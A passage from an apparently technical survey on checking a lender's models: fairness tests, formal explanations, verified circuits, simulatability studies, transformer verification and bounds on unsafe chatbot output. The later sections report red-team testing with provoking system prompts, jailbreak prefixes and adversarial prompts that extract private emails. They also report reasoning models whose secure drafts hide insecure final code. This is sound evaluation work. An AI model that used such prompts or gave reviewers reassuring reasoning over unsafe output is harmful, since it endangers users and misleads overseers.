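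The lender can add rules like these to the set $D$, but people who are improbable but possible are harder to exclude, because a rule that removes every 89-year-old who works long hours could hide unfair treatment of a real applicant. The lender should start by running Galhotra and colleagues' attribute-changing test on its held-out applications, so that at least one person in every counterexample is real.

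*Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features* (Cooper and Bousdira, 2026) shows that leaving out a constraint between features can also make an unfair rule look fair. In its example, an adoption agency may consider whether each parent is of the same race as the child, but must not discriminate against mixed-race couples. The agency approves a couple if both parents share the child's race, or if neither does but they share each other's. This rule approves every same-race couple and refuses every mixed-race one, because two parents who both share the child's race must also share each other's. If that constraint is left out, the approval of two parents who match the child seems to depend only on permitted facts.

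Including the constraints, however, can hide unfair treatment. Suppose that only women can take a three-month parental leave, and that an employer refuses a bonus to all women. A woman who took the leave has no possible male counterpart, so no comparison with a man can prove that the employer treated her unfairly.

Cooper and Bousdira therefore judge a decision by its explanations. An explanation is a minimal set of fields whose values guarantee the decision for every possible person who shares them, and it does not count if another explanation covers all the same people and more. A decision is fair if at least one explanation contains no protected attribute. The only explanation for refusing this woman is her sex, so the decision is unfair. But if the employer refuses the bonus to everyone who took the leave, the explanation is the leave, and the decision counts as fair, although the rule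 can exclude only women.

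## Checking whether a model can be interpreted

Cooper and Bousdira's fairness test requires an explanation for each decision, and the lender's interpretability specification requires one for every refusal. People who call a model interpretable may mean that its explanations are faithful (they match what the model computes), that they are small, or that a person can use them. A program can sometimes prove that an explanation is faithful and that no smaller one would do, because both are facts about the model. To find out whether people can use the explanation, the lender has to test it on them.

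An explanation can be good in one of these ways and fail in the others. A complete list of the network's weights is faithful, but no applicant could learn anything from it. "Your income was too low" is short and clear but may be false.

### Reasons that settle a decision

A sufficient reason is a set of fields whose values fix the decision whatever the other fields contain. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, define it for models with yes-or-no fields. If $x_S$ stands for the values that application $x$ has in a set of fields $S$, then $S$ is a sufficient reason for the decision $f(x)$ when

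$$\forall x':\ x'_S=x_S\ \Rightarrow\ f(x')=f(x).$$

Suppose a lender gives 4 points for an income above \$40,000, 2 for low debts, 2 for at least two years in the current job and 1 for owning a home, and approves anyone with 6 points or more. It refuses an applicant who meets none of these conditions. The low income is a sufficient reason for the refusal, because the other fields can add at most 5 points. High debts and a short time in the job are together also sufficient, because income and home ownership can add at most 5. High debts alone are not sufficient, because the other fields could bring the score to 7.

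Both reasons are subset-minimal, meaning that dropping any field from either one would leave the decision open. A program can find a subset-minimal reason by starting with all the fields and deleting them one at a time, putting a field back if the rest no longer fix the decision. The result depends on the order: testing income first leaves debts and job, while testing it last leaves income alone, which is the smallest reason.

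Barceló and colleagues worked out how hard such questions are to answer for three kinds of model. In the table, "fast" means the time needed grows only polynomially with model size.

| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do these fields fix the decision? | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| Do some $k$ fields or fewer fix it? | NP-complete | Fast | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
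| Can changing $k$ fields or fewer reverse it? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| How many ways of filling in the other fields lead to approval? | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

For a linear model, the program can rank the fields by how many points each one took off the applicant's score, then add them to the reason in that order until the remaining fields cannot reverse the refusal. For a neural network, even checking a proposed reason is as hard as proving robustness. Finding a small reason is probably harder still, because the program has to find fields that guarantee the refusal however the others are filled in.

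The NP-complete entry for trees concerns only finding the smallest reason. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) notes that a program can quickly find a subset-minimal reason for a tree, but that this becomes NP-hard if the reason may have exceptions. The difficulty is that adding a field to such a reason can make it worse. Under the points rule, high debts lead to a refusal in six of the eight ways of filling in the other fields, or 75%. Adding that the applicant has held the same job for years lowers the figure to 50%. A program that deletes fields one at a time can therefore stop too early.

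A lender may also want to know whether a set of fields determines the decision for every applicant, not just for one. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) proves that checking this is hard even for linear models. A field outside the set can change the decision only if some combination of values for the fields inside it brings the score close enough to the pass mark, and finding such a combination can be as hard as choosing numbers from a list that add up to a given total. This check is easy for a scorecard with small whole-number points, because a program can keep a list of the possible totals.

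These are worst-case results for yes-or-no fields, and Barceló and colleagues do not claim that computational difficulty is the right measure of interpretability. The results still help the lender choose a model. The lender's specification allows at most four fields per refusal, and with 30 fields there are 27,405 sets of four. If the model is a network, the lender should first try deleting fields one at a time, which takes at most 30 verifier queries. Only refusals with more than four fields left then need a search through the sets of four. But each query lets many fields vary over their whole range, and bound propagation gives loose bounds on regions that large, so the verifier may often return "unknown", a problem that a linear model avoids.

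### Circuits that provably match the network

Sufficient reasons concern a model's inputs. To explain what happens inside a network, researchers look for a circuit, a subset of its components that is said to account for a particular behaviour. They test the circuit by removing all the other components. The remaining components still need input from the removed ones, so researchers substitute values such as zero or an average, which they call patching.

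A circuit that agrees with the network on a few test inputs may disagree on inputs close to them. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore use a verifier to prove agreement over whole regions. Let $f_G$ be the full network, $f_C$ the circuit, $\alpha$ the values that stand in for the removed components and $Z$ a set of inputs, such as all small changes to some examples. The circuit is input-robust if

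$$\|f_C(z\mid\alpha)-f_G(z)\|\le\delta\quad\text{for every } z\in Z,$$

which means that its output is always within δ of the network's. It is patching-robust if, on each example, its output stays within δ of the network's when $\alpha$ takes any values that the removed components could produce on inputs in $Z$. The verifier checks either condition by joining the network and the circuit into one larger network, as in the fairness proofs.

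The full network always agrees with itself, so agreement is worth little unless the circuit is also small. Hadad and colleagues define four grades of minimality and illustrate them with a toy network. It has two yes-or-no inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and six components:

- $v_1$ copies $x_2$.
- $v_2$ and $v_3$ both copy $x_1$.
- $v_4$ and $v_5$ both compute the XOR of $x_1$ and $x_2$, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1.
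- $v_6$ is always 0.

The output is the XOR of all six, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The duplicates cancel, so the output always equals $x_2$. A removed component counts as 0.

| Grade | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of the components breaks the circuit. | $v_1, v_6$. Only $v_1$ matters. |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it. | $v_1, v_2, v_3$. Removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together does no harm. |
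| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it. | $v_2, v_4$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No circuit with fewer components works. | $v_1$ |

(Hadad and colleagues use the first five components as their example of the weakest grade, but that circuit is locally minimal too.)

Deleting components one at a time is sure to reach a subset-minimal circuit only if adding components can never break a working one. Sufficient reasons always have this property, since a decision guaranteed by some fixed fields stays guaranteed when more are fixed. Circuits may lack it. For example, $v_1$ may work alone but fail when $v_2$ is added. Hadad and colleagues prove that circuits have the property if the verifier checks both kinds of robustness, the patching region includes the input region, and any mixture of values that the components take on different inputs counts as possible.

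A verification program can also sometimes prove that a circuit is the smallest possible. It looks for small groups of components whose removal breaks the full network. Every working circuit must contain at least one member of each group, which gives a lower limit on its size. In some runs, the circuit found by deleting components was exactly this size.

The experiments compared proved circuits with circuits from a sampling method. Each circuit had to explain the network's output on three images, and the proved circuits also had to explain its output on all small changes to those images.

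| Network | Components | Average size, sampled | Average size, proved | Sampled circuits that held over the whole region | Average time per proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small images) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 min |
| MNIST (digits) | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 min |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 filters | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 min |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 8 filters | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 min |

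Sampling took less than half a second per circuit. The proved circuits were only slightly larger, and all of them held over the region. But sampling was a weak baseline because it checked only the three original images. Checking altered copies too would probably have given better results, and would have taken a small fraction of the verifier's time.

When the proofs had to cover every way of filling in the removed components, the CIFAR-10 circuits kept an average of 66 of the 72 filters. Such a circuit is faithful but explains very little. The networks are also tiny, and the one for digits has 10,479 parameters. A lender's credit network could be about that size, so the method may work on it, but it would only produce a list of numbered neurons for each group of applications. An engineer would still have to work out what those neurons do.

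### Certifying findings in language models

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves more limited statements about a much larger network, GPT-2 small, an early language model with 124 million parameters. The model's attention heads control how much each word draws on the words before it. Earlier researchers had labelled two heads in the first layer, numbers 1 and 10, as detectors of repeated names. When such a head reaches the second occurrence of a name in a sentence, it should give the most weight to the first occurrence.

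Head 10 behaved as expected on all 60 test sentences, and head 1 on 36. The researchers then allowed small changes to the numbers that represent the words. At a radius of 0.0005, they could certify head 10 on all 60 sentences and head 1 on only one. They describe this difference as invisible when inspecting single inputs, but head 1 had already done worse on the unchanged sentences. At a radius of 0.002, they could certify neither head.

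These regions are very small. By the researchers' calibration, a radius of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other word, so a certificate covers only the original sentence. The certificate shows that a finding does not depend on tiny numerical details, but not that it carries over to other sentences. Only the first-layer certificates are complete proofs. For deeper layers, the method estimates the error from samples and multiplies it by a safety factor.

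### Compact proofs

A good explanation of a network should make it easier to prove things about it. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a measure in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, and worked out how the networks did it by inspecting their weights. Each network's single attention head gives about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the next lower one, and the network then copies the number that gets the most attention.

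They then proved lower limits on accuracy, using more or less of this explanation. The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million possible inputs | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Split the network into separate paths and check each one | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of how the paths work | about 2 million | 70.2% |

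An explanation of a network's mechanism lets the proof skip cases. Where the explanation leaves something out, the proof must use the worst case, so an unfaithful explanation gives a weak guarantee. The length of the proof and the strength of the guarantee together measure how simple and faithful the explanation is. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this method for grading such explanations, whatever their source.

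The main obstacle is noise, meaning parts of the weights that look random and fit no explanation. Their real effect is small, but a proof has to allow for the case where their errors all add up in the same direction, and this possible error grows with every component. Some of the shorter proofs guaranteed an accuracy of only about 0.0003%. Those proofs were for networks with one layer, so the problem is likely to be much worse in deep ones.

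The lender could use this method to try to prove that its model agrees with a simple points rule on, say, 95% of possible applications. If the proof succeeded, the points rule would be an explanation of the model with a known error rate. The lender could not use the method to prove that the model predicts repayment, because no formula gives the right answer for whether an applicant will repay.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

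When a proof is not feasible, the lender can at least check that an explanation depends on what the model has learned. Adebayo and colleagues introduced the best-known check of this kind in 2018 for saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly most influenced a classifier's output. The check replaces the network's weights with random numbers and computes the map again. Some maps still looked plausible after this change, which means they cannot be used to determine what the network learned.

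*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar findings for other methods, including circuit discovery. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity related to the people's emotions, because it ran a very large number of comparisons without correcting for chance.

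The paper's remedy is a hypothesis test. Choose a score $T$ for how well the explanation fits, apply the same method to $B$ randomised versions of the network, and compute

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\text{number of randomised networks that score at least } T}{B+1}.$$

With 20 randomised networks, the explanation can pass at the usual 5% level only if none of them does as well as the real network. If one does, $\hat p$ is 2/21, or 9.5%.

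Comparing a model with randomised copies of itself can overturn results that look strong. One experiment used probes, simple classifiers that try to read a piece of information from a network's internal values. On 1,000 sentences from film reviews, probes on every layer of the language model BERT told positive from negative far better than chance. But no layer did significantly better than the same layer in 100 randomised copies of BERT. The words themselves carry much of the information, and random layers preserve some of it. In a similar test with parts of speech, only the middle layers did better than the randomised copies.

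The choice of what to randomise determines what the test compares. Randomising everything tests whether training made any difference, while keeping the trained word representations and randomising only the later layers tests whether those layers add anything. A lender can run either version on a small credit network in minutes. If its tool for ranking the most important fields ranks them much the same way for a randomised network, the lender should stop using the tool. If the rankings differ, the tool has passed only a minimal check, since an explanation can depend on the training and still be wrong.

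### Statistical tests of circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested six published circuits against three strict requirements:

- **Equivalence.** On random examples of the task, the circuit and the full network each do better than the other about half the time.
- **Independence.** After the circuit's removal, the performance of what remains is unrelated to the full network's performance.
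- **Minimality.** Removing any connection from the circuit matters more than removing a connection that the researchers had added at random.

| Task of the circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tasks with circuits that researchers built into the network | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Completing Python documentation | Failed | Failed | Passed |
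| Naming the person who receives something | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Completing a date range with a later year | Failed | Failed | Failed |

The last two circuits come from GPT-2 small, and the two above them from toy networks. Despite the failures, the two GPT-2 circuits matched the network better than random circuits with 90% of its connections did. They were also larger than necessary, since the researchers could remove about half of the connections from the circuit for years, and a fifth from the other, with little effect.

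Passing a strict test is weaker evidence than failing one, because each test assumes that the circuit is ideal and the circuit passes unless there is enough evidence against that assumption. A small sample therefore makes it easier to pass, as it does in a release test that checks only for significant harm. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real fault. A team that wants to rely on a circuit should instead assume that its error is too large until there is evidence that it is within a tolerance.

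Even if a circuit passes every test, many others may pass too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR and tried every possible circuit. They found 85 that reproduced the network's answers perfectly. Each had on average 536 consistent interpretations of what its neurons compute, which gave about 45,500 explanations in all, most of them incompatible with one another. When they widened the layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Selecting for simplicity still left more than one explanation.

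Interventions can help researchers choose between circuits that reproduce the same outputs. Suppose two components, $A$ and $B$, each copy the input, and the network outputs 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit with only $A$ or only $B$ reproduces every output. But if a researcher forces $B$ to be 1, the network always outputs 1, while the circuit with only $A$ still follows the input. Only the circuit with both components matches the network under every such intervention. In a large network, nobody knows beforehand which interventions will distinguish the candidate circuits.

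Any of the 85 circuits is good enough for an engineer who wants to predict the network's outputs on the inputs that the researchers tested. But if the lender wants to tell a court why the model refused somebody, thousands of incompatible explanations are a serious problem.

### Asking people to predict the model

A true and irreducible explanation can still mislead. Suppose the lender with the points rule tells its applicant that high debts and a short time in the job were enough for a refusal. The applicant pays off the debts, stays in the job for two years and applies again. The lender refuses again because the score is now 4. The explanation gave values that were enough for a refusal, but the applicant read it as a list of what to change to get approved.

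Researchers test for such misunderstandings by asking people to predict the model's outputs. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions of this test. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, a person sees an input, the output and an explanation, and predicts the output for a changed input. Counterfactual simulation would expose the applicant's mistake. In both versions, the important result is how much more accurate these predictions are than those of people who have not seen the explanation.

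Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a counterfactual study on GPT-4's explanations of its own answers. They chose 50 yes-or-no general-knowledge questions and made seven altered versions of each. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to the original question and predicted its answer to an altered one, with and without the explanation. They were asked to predict the model's answer, not to give their own. The explanations made the predictions more accurate, and participants' written comments suggest that they used the explanations.

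The study doesn't show that the explanations were faithful. A model can write a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached an answer, and that explanation may still help people predict its later answers. The lender therefore needs one test for whether the explanations help people predict the model's answers and another for whether they match its computation.

For such a study, the lender would randomly assign people to work with or without its explanations. It should use equal numbers of approved and refused applications. Its model approves 59% of applicants, so in an ordinary sample, someone who always answered "approved" would be right 59% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in accuracy from 60% to 70%, with a 5% risk of a false pass, the lender needs about 280 independent predictions in each group. Twenty people making 14 predictions each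 would provide less evidence than that, because some people are better at the task than others. The lender should also recruit people who resemble its applicants, because its own data scientists would probably do well with explanations that confuse everybody else.

### Letting a language model stand in for the person

A study with people is slow and expensive to repeat for every new model, so researchers have tried to replace the people with another model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains one stand-in with explanations and another without, and scores the explanations by the difference:

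$$\text{Sim}=\text{accuracy with explanations}-\text{accuracy without explanations}.$$

Both stand-ins predict the outputs of the model under study. The paper justifies the method by citing earlier work in which such scores correlated with people's ratings of how useful explanations were.

The score depends heavily on which model stands in for people. Hong and Roth also gave their task to two language models. The explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by an average of 30 to 32 percentage points and the stronger model's by 15 to 16, because the stronger model could already predict many of the answers without them. With an even stronger model, the gain might disappear, although the explanations would be just as useful to people.

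*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can go wrong. Four language models were asked to predict the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that guesses a person's profession from a biography. The classifiers were wrong on half of the test cases, so a language model that always gave the correct label would score 50%. Yet language models given only the class names, with no examples or explanations, scored above 70% on several datasets. To do so, they must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, presumably because the same texts misled them. They were solving the task themselves, and explanations added only small gains for three of the four language models, while the pattern was reversed for the fourth.

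Hiding the class names behind labels such as "Class 1" is meant to make the stand-in learn from the explanations, but Poché and colleagues showed that this fails when an explanation merely names the predicted class. Once the stand-in learned that Class 1 goes with "surgeon", it could go back to solving the task itself. This explanation scored higher than every genuine method they tried. They recommend including it as a baseline in every such test, using several stand-ins, and testing mostly on cases that the classifier gets wrong.

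This risk is smaller for a credit model, since a language model has less prior knowledge of how a particular lender scores people. But a language model can add up forty weighted fields, which no applicant could follow, so it would approve an explanation that is useless to people.

The lender can still save work with a stand-in if it measures the stand-in's errors. It could have people and the stand-in predict the same cases using several kinds of explanation, good and bad. If the stand-in ranks the explanations as people do, the lender can use it to check routine updates of the model, and repeat the study with people when the form of the explanation or the stand-in changes. If the rankings differ, the lender has no automated test of whether people can use its explanations and has to keep running studies with people.

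## Checking language models for bias and unsafe output

Suppose the lender adds a chatbot that answers customers' questions about loans. The chatbot must not promise a loan that the lender may refuse, reveal another customer's details or give women worse advice than men. It is much harder to check than a credit model, because customers can type anything and the same question can get different answers.

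### Two sources of chance

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. The program running the model draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until it draws an end marker. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the response to prompt $x$ breaks a given rule. A tester could try to bound $p(x)$ for one prompt, its average over a population of prompts, or its maximum over all prompts.

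A tester who can see only the responses cannot feasibly find the maximum over all prompts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ prompts of ten tokens, and each further token multiplies the number by 50,000. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a black-box verifier has to query every prompt in the worst case, since any untried prompt could fail. A proof that covers all prompts therefore has to use the model's weights or some other structure.

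### Proofs for transformers

Language models are transformers, and attention is the hardest part of a transformer to verify. For each token, an attention head scores every token it can draw on by multiplying a list of numbers called the query with another called the key. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head returns the weighted average of a third set of numbers, the values. If an attacker can change the input, the query and the keys both vary, so the verifier has to bound products of two varying numbers and then the softmax of the results.

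Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, solve the softmax step exactly when the verifier has only a range for each score. Softmax weights are proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$. Suppose three tokens have values 0, 1 and 4, and $e^{\text{score}}$ lies between 1 and 2 for each. The weighted average of the values is lowest when the tokens with the smallest values get the largest possible scores and the rest get the smallest, so the verifier only has to find the cut-off between the two groups. The four possible cut-offs give averages of 1.67, 1.25, 1.2 and 1.67, so the exact minimum is 1.2. Bounding each weight separately would give a looser lower bound of 1.0. For $K$ tokens, the method compares $K+1$ cases instead of $2^K$.

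*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) improves the bound on products. If $q$ and $k$ both lie between 0 and 1, then $qk\le q$ and $qk\le k$. An earlier verifier used the same one of these bounds for every product. The new method uses the weighted average $(1-\alpha)q+\alpha k$ and adjusts $\alpha$ for each product to tighten the final result, much as α-CROWN adjusts its slopes for ReLU units.

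In *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, Ataei (2026) proves that finding the exact worst case for a single head is NP-hard with as few as two tokens, if the query varies too. The paper's certificates treat all the products in a head together, using conic programming, a kind of optimisation. They are more precise than CROWN's, whose error was typically 8 to 22 times as large when the query varied, but they are far slower to compute. For a head reading five tokens, a typical bound took 22 seconds, compared with about a hundredth of a second for CROWN. For a head reading thirteen, it took over six minutes.

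Agarwal and colleagues translate a one-layer transformer into a weighted automaton, a much simpler machine with a finite number of states, for which verification algorithms already exist. The translation requires a matrix with a row for every string up to some length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, strings of at most two tokens give 2.5 billion rows. The researchers have not tried the method on a real transformer.

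| Work | What it certified | Allowed change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi | Image classifiers with one attention block | Every pixel, by up to 0.03 | Telling 0 from 1 with 16 image patches: proofs for 78% of images, up from 20%. All ten digits: 1.2%, up from 0.1%. |
| Liu and colleagues | Classifiers of 1 to 6 layers that judge whether a review is positive | The numbers that represent one word | A certified radius up to 3.6 times the earlier method's |
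| Ataei | Each of the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, separately | Every token the head reads, by 0.1% of its size | Every bound overshot the worst case by at most 10% of the range in which the output could move. |

None of these results comes close to a proof about a chatbot. The largest complete network in the table has six layers and chooses between two labels, while Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers and writes text. The single-head results do not combine into a certificate for GPT-2, because errors grow from one layer to the next. Ataei found that CROWN's bounds were about a hundred times too large on the nonlinear part of just one GPT-2 block. The allowed changes are shifts in the numbers that represent a word, and most are too small to turn it into a different word.

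### Bounding the risk of one prompt

A tester who fixes the prompt can get much stronger guarantees. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes bounds on $p(x)$ that hold with certainty, not just at some confidence level. The specification consists of a prompt, a maximum response length, a highest acceptable $p(x)$ and an oracle, which here is any program that reads a complete response and always gives the same verdict on it.

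The algorithm has access to the model's probability for every next token, so it can compute the probability $\mu(s)$ of a whole response $s$ as the product of its tokens' probabilities. It explores responses from most to least likely. Suppose the lender forbids the chatbot to promise a loan, and a customer asks whether she will get one.

1. The first run of the model gives "Maybe" a probability of 70%, "Yes" 25% and everything else 5%.
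2. "Maybe" is the likeliest start, so BEAVER runs the model on it. The response ends there with a probability of 80%. "Maybe" is therefore the complete response 56% of the time, and the oracle accepts it.
3. The likeliest unexplored start is now "Yes". The response ends there with a probability of 60%, so "Yes" is the complete response 15% of the time, and the oracle rejects it.

At any point, if $B$ is the set of responses found to break the rule and $C$ the set found to comply,

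$$\sum_{s\in B}\mu(s)\ \le\ p(x)\ \le\ 1-\sum_{s\in C}\mu(s).$$

After three runs, $p(x)$ is between 15% and 44%. If the lender tolerates at most 10%, it can stop, because the prompt is certainly too risky. Otherwise BEAVER continues until every unexplored start has a probability below a chosen threshold. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method exploring one start per run can reach this point in fewer runs.

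The experiments covered five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using 300 prompts per task. Each prompt combined an ordinary request with a system prompt designed to provoke bad behaviour, and responses had at most 32 tokens. The oracle for code was a set of rules for spotting insecure lines, and the oracle for toxicity was the classifier Detoxify. In the table, "risky" means that $p(x)$ is certainly above 10%, and "safe" means it is certainly at most 10%.

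| Model | Insecure code: risky / safe / undecided | Toxic text: risky / safe / undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

A model's rank on one task is a poor predictor of its rank on the other. Qwen3-4B was the least toxic model but wrote insecure code about as often as most of the others. BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt and, by working on 32 prompts at once, finished a task in under 25 minutes. It used one graphics processor for most models. Nearly half of the code prompts remained undecided. To classify a prompt as safe, BEAVER has to find acceptable responses that together make up 90% of the probability, and in free text that probability can be spread over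 an enormous number of wordings.

In the paper's main comparison, BEAVER certified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as sampling did, but the sampling method also had to reach certainty, by adding up the probabilities of the distinct responses it drew. Sampling can do much better if the tester accepts a small risk of error. If at least four out of ten sampled responses are toxic, the true rate is above 10% with more than 95% confidence. On average, Gemma-3-12B's responses were toxic at least 68% of the time, and a prompt with that rate would fail the ten-response test 98% of the time. The test takes at most 320 runs of the model, compared with an average of 595 for BEAVER. Unlike BEAVER, though, it might wrongly flag a few prompts out of 300 as risky.

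BEAVER has a clearer advantage when bad responses are rare. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that if a sample contains no harmful response, the lower confidence limit on the probability of harm is zero, so the sample cannot show that the model is capable of harm. With its tolerance set to 0.1% and enough runs, BEAVER finds every response with a probability above 0.1%. It can still miss harm spread across thousands of less likely wordings.

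Wadhwa and colleagues also tested two models that write out their reasoning before answering. The reasoning often contained a secure draft of the code, which would have satisfied a reviewer who read nothing else. But for 22% of these drafts from one model and 49% from the other, the final answer had more than a 10% chance of being insecure.

The method needs the next-token probabilities, so it suits developers and users of open-weight models but not a lender that reaches its chatbot through a vendor's service. The limits hold only when responses are sampled from the model's unmodified probabilities. Length is probably the worst obstacle for the lender, because its chatbot may write several hundred tokens and these tests allowed only 32. A proof that Detoxify would rarely flag the responses also doesn't account for Detoxify's own errors.

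### Certificates over a distribution of prompts

Customers will not all type the same prompt, so the lender also wants to know the average of $p(x)$. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) provides a programming language for this. The tester writes a short program that generates random prompts, and that program defines the population to which the result applies. The prompts come from a graph whose nodes are things a prompt could mention and whose edges join related things. For the lender, nodes could include types of loan, recent life events and customers' worries. The program picks a random group of connected nodes and fits them into a sentence template. It can also produce a conversation by following a random path through a graph of related questions, or turn the resulting description into an image.

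Certification then uses ordinary statistics. Lumos draws $N$ independent prompts, an oracle counts the acceptable responses, and the exact binomial limit from the section on sample sizes gives a range for the true rate of acceptable responses. Prompts that developers have collected by hand would not support the same conclusion, because they are not a random sample.

Chaudhary and colleagues used Lumos to test Qwen-VL, a model that interprets images, on driving scenes. They concluded with high confidence that its advice was safe at most 10% of the time in scenes with a right turn in the rain. They also tested the 4-billion-parameter language model Qwen-3 by running BEAVER on each sampled prompt, and found with 95% confidence that it had at least a 24% chance of revealing a private email address under adversarial prompts.

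Wadhwa and colleagues combined the two steps in the same way. They drew their 300 prompts at random from a larger set, counted those that BEAVER had proved risky and computed a binomial lower limit. With 95% confidence, every model was risky on at least 42% of the prompts about email addresses. The paper's introduction gives this figure for all three tasks, but the detailed results include limits as low as 27% for insecure code and 14% for toxic text. Undecided prompts count as not risky, so the true shares may be higher.

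The 42% may be weaker evidence of leaked secrets than it seems. Each prompt listed five people at one company with their addresses and then named a sixth person. A model could infer the company's address format and guess the sixth address, and the oracle would count a correct guess as a leak. A certificate of this kind is exact about the specification the tester wrote, but the statistics don't test whether that specification captures what the tester cares about.

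In earlier work from 2024, Chaudhary and others certified language models for counterfactual bias. Their specification covers a set of prompts that differ only in the group they mention, such as women or men. Each trial draws a random prefix, for example a jailbreak (text meant to make the model ignore its safety training), puts it in front of every prompt in the set and checks the responses for bias. Repeating this with independent prefixes gives a binomial range for the probability of an unbiased set of responses. Lumos can express the same specification as a short program. The specification adapts individual fairness to language models, but the tester samples pairs of prompts instead of covering all of them and tolerates some failures.

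### Comparing a changed name with a neutral edit

Tests that swap a name or a pronoun and count changed answers can overstate bias, because language models often change their answers after any edit. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) gave 919 medical exam questions to the model DeepSeek-R1 and then changed the patient's gender. The answer changed in 14.9% of cases. When they instead reworded one sentence without changing its meaning, the answer changed in 14.1% of cases. The difference is only 0.8 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

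The neutral edit must change as much of the text as the edit being tested. In one set of questions about whether a patient could manage at home, a small Llama model changed 6% of its answers when a paraphrase altered 5% of the tokens, and 14% when it altered 60%. Comparing a one-word swap with a thorough rewrite would therefore make the swap look harmless. Yang and colleagues had a language model write paraphrases that altered the same share of tokens as each targeted edit.

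They then repeated a published study that had found two Llama models sensitive to patients' gender and style of writing. It used 100 patient descriptions, three questions about care and four kinds of edit. Of 120 statistical comparisons with matched paraphrases, five were significant, all for the smaller model's reaction to more expressive language. Neither swapping nor removing the patient's gender had a significant effect. In scenarios about decisions such as lending and hiring, none of 14 comparisons of race, sex and age was significant, although some raw effects were large enough to raise a 50% chance of approval to 73%.

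These results don't show that language models are unbiased. With 919 questions, an excess of three or four percentage points over a neutral edit would be hard to rule out, and the study with 100 patients could miss larger ones. A paraphrase can also change the meaning slightly, so a real effect has to be larger to stand out. To show that its chatbot is fair, a lender needs evidence that the excess is within a tolerance, as in a release test.

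Counting changed answers also ignores their direction. Suppose that swapping the applicant's sex changes 149 of 1,000 recommendations and a neutral edit changes 141. The chatbot is erratic if the 149 changes favour men 75 times and women 74 times, but biased if they favour men 110 times and women 39 times. Yang and colleagues found an effect of this kind when they asked Qwen3-32B whether short biographies described professors or nurses. Changing a biography from male to female altered only 0.7 percentage points more answers than a paraphrase did, but it consistently lowered the odds of "professor", by enough to reduce a 50% probability to 38%. The model's probabilities were nearly always too close to 0 or 1 for this shift to change the answer, but it would matter in a closer decision.

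The comparison helps establish why an answer changed, which matters if someone accuses the lender of discrimination. But a chatbot that changes its recommendation after one in seven harmless rewordings treats similar applicants differently whether or not sex is the cause, so the lender should not let it decide loans.

### Average failure and deliberate attack

A certificate over a distribution of prompts bounds the average of $p(x)$, but an attacker can pick the worst prompt and reuse it. That prompt may be one that the tester's program can never generate, such as a string of odd symbols that no customer would type.

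Random responses give an attacker a second advantage, because the same prompt may work on a later attempt. If attempts are independent, the probability of at least one failure in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p(x))^n.$$

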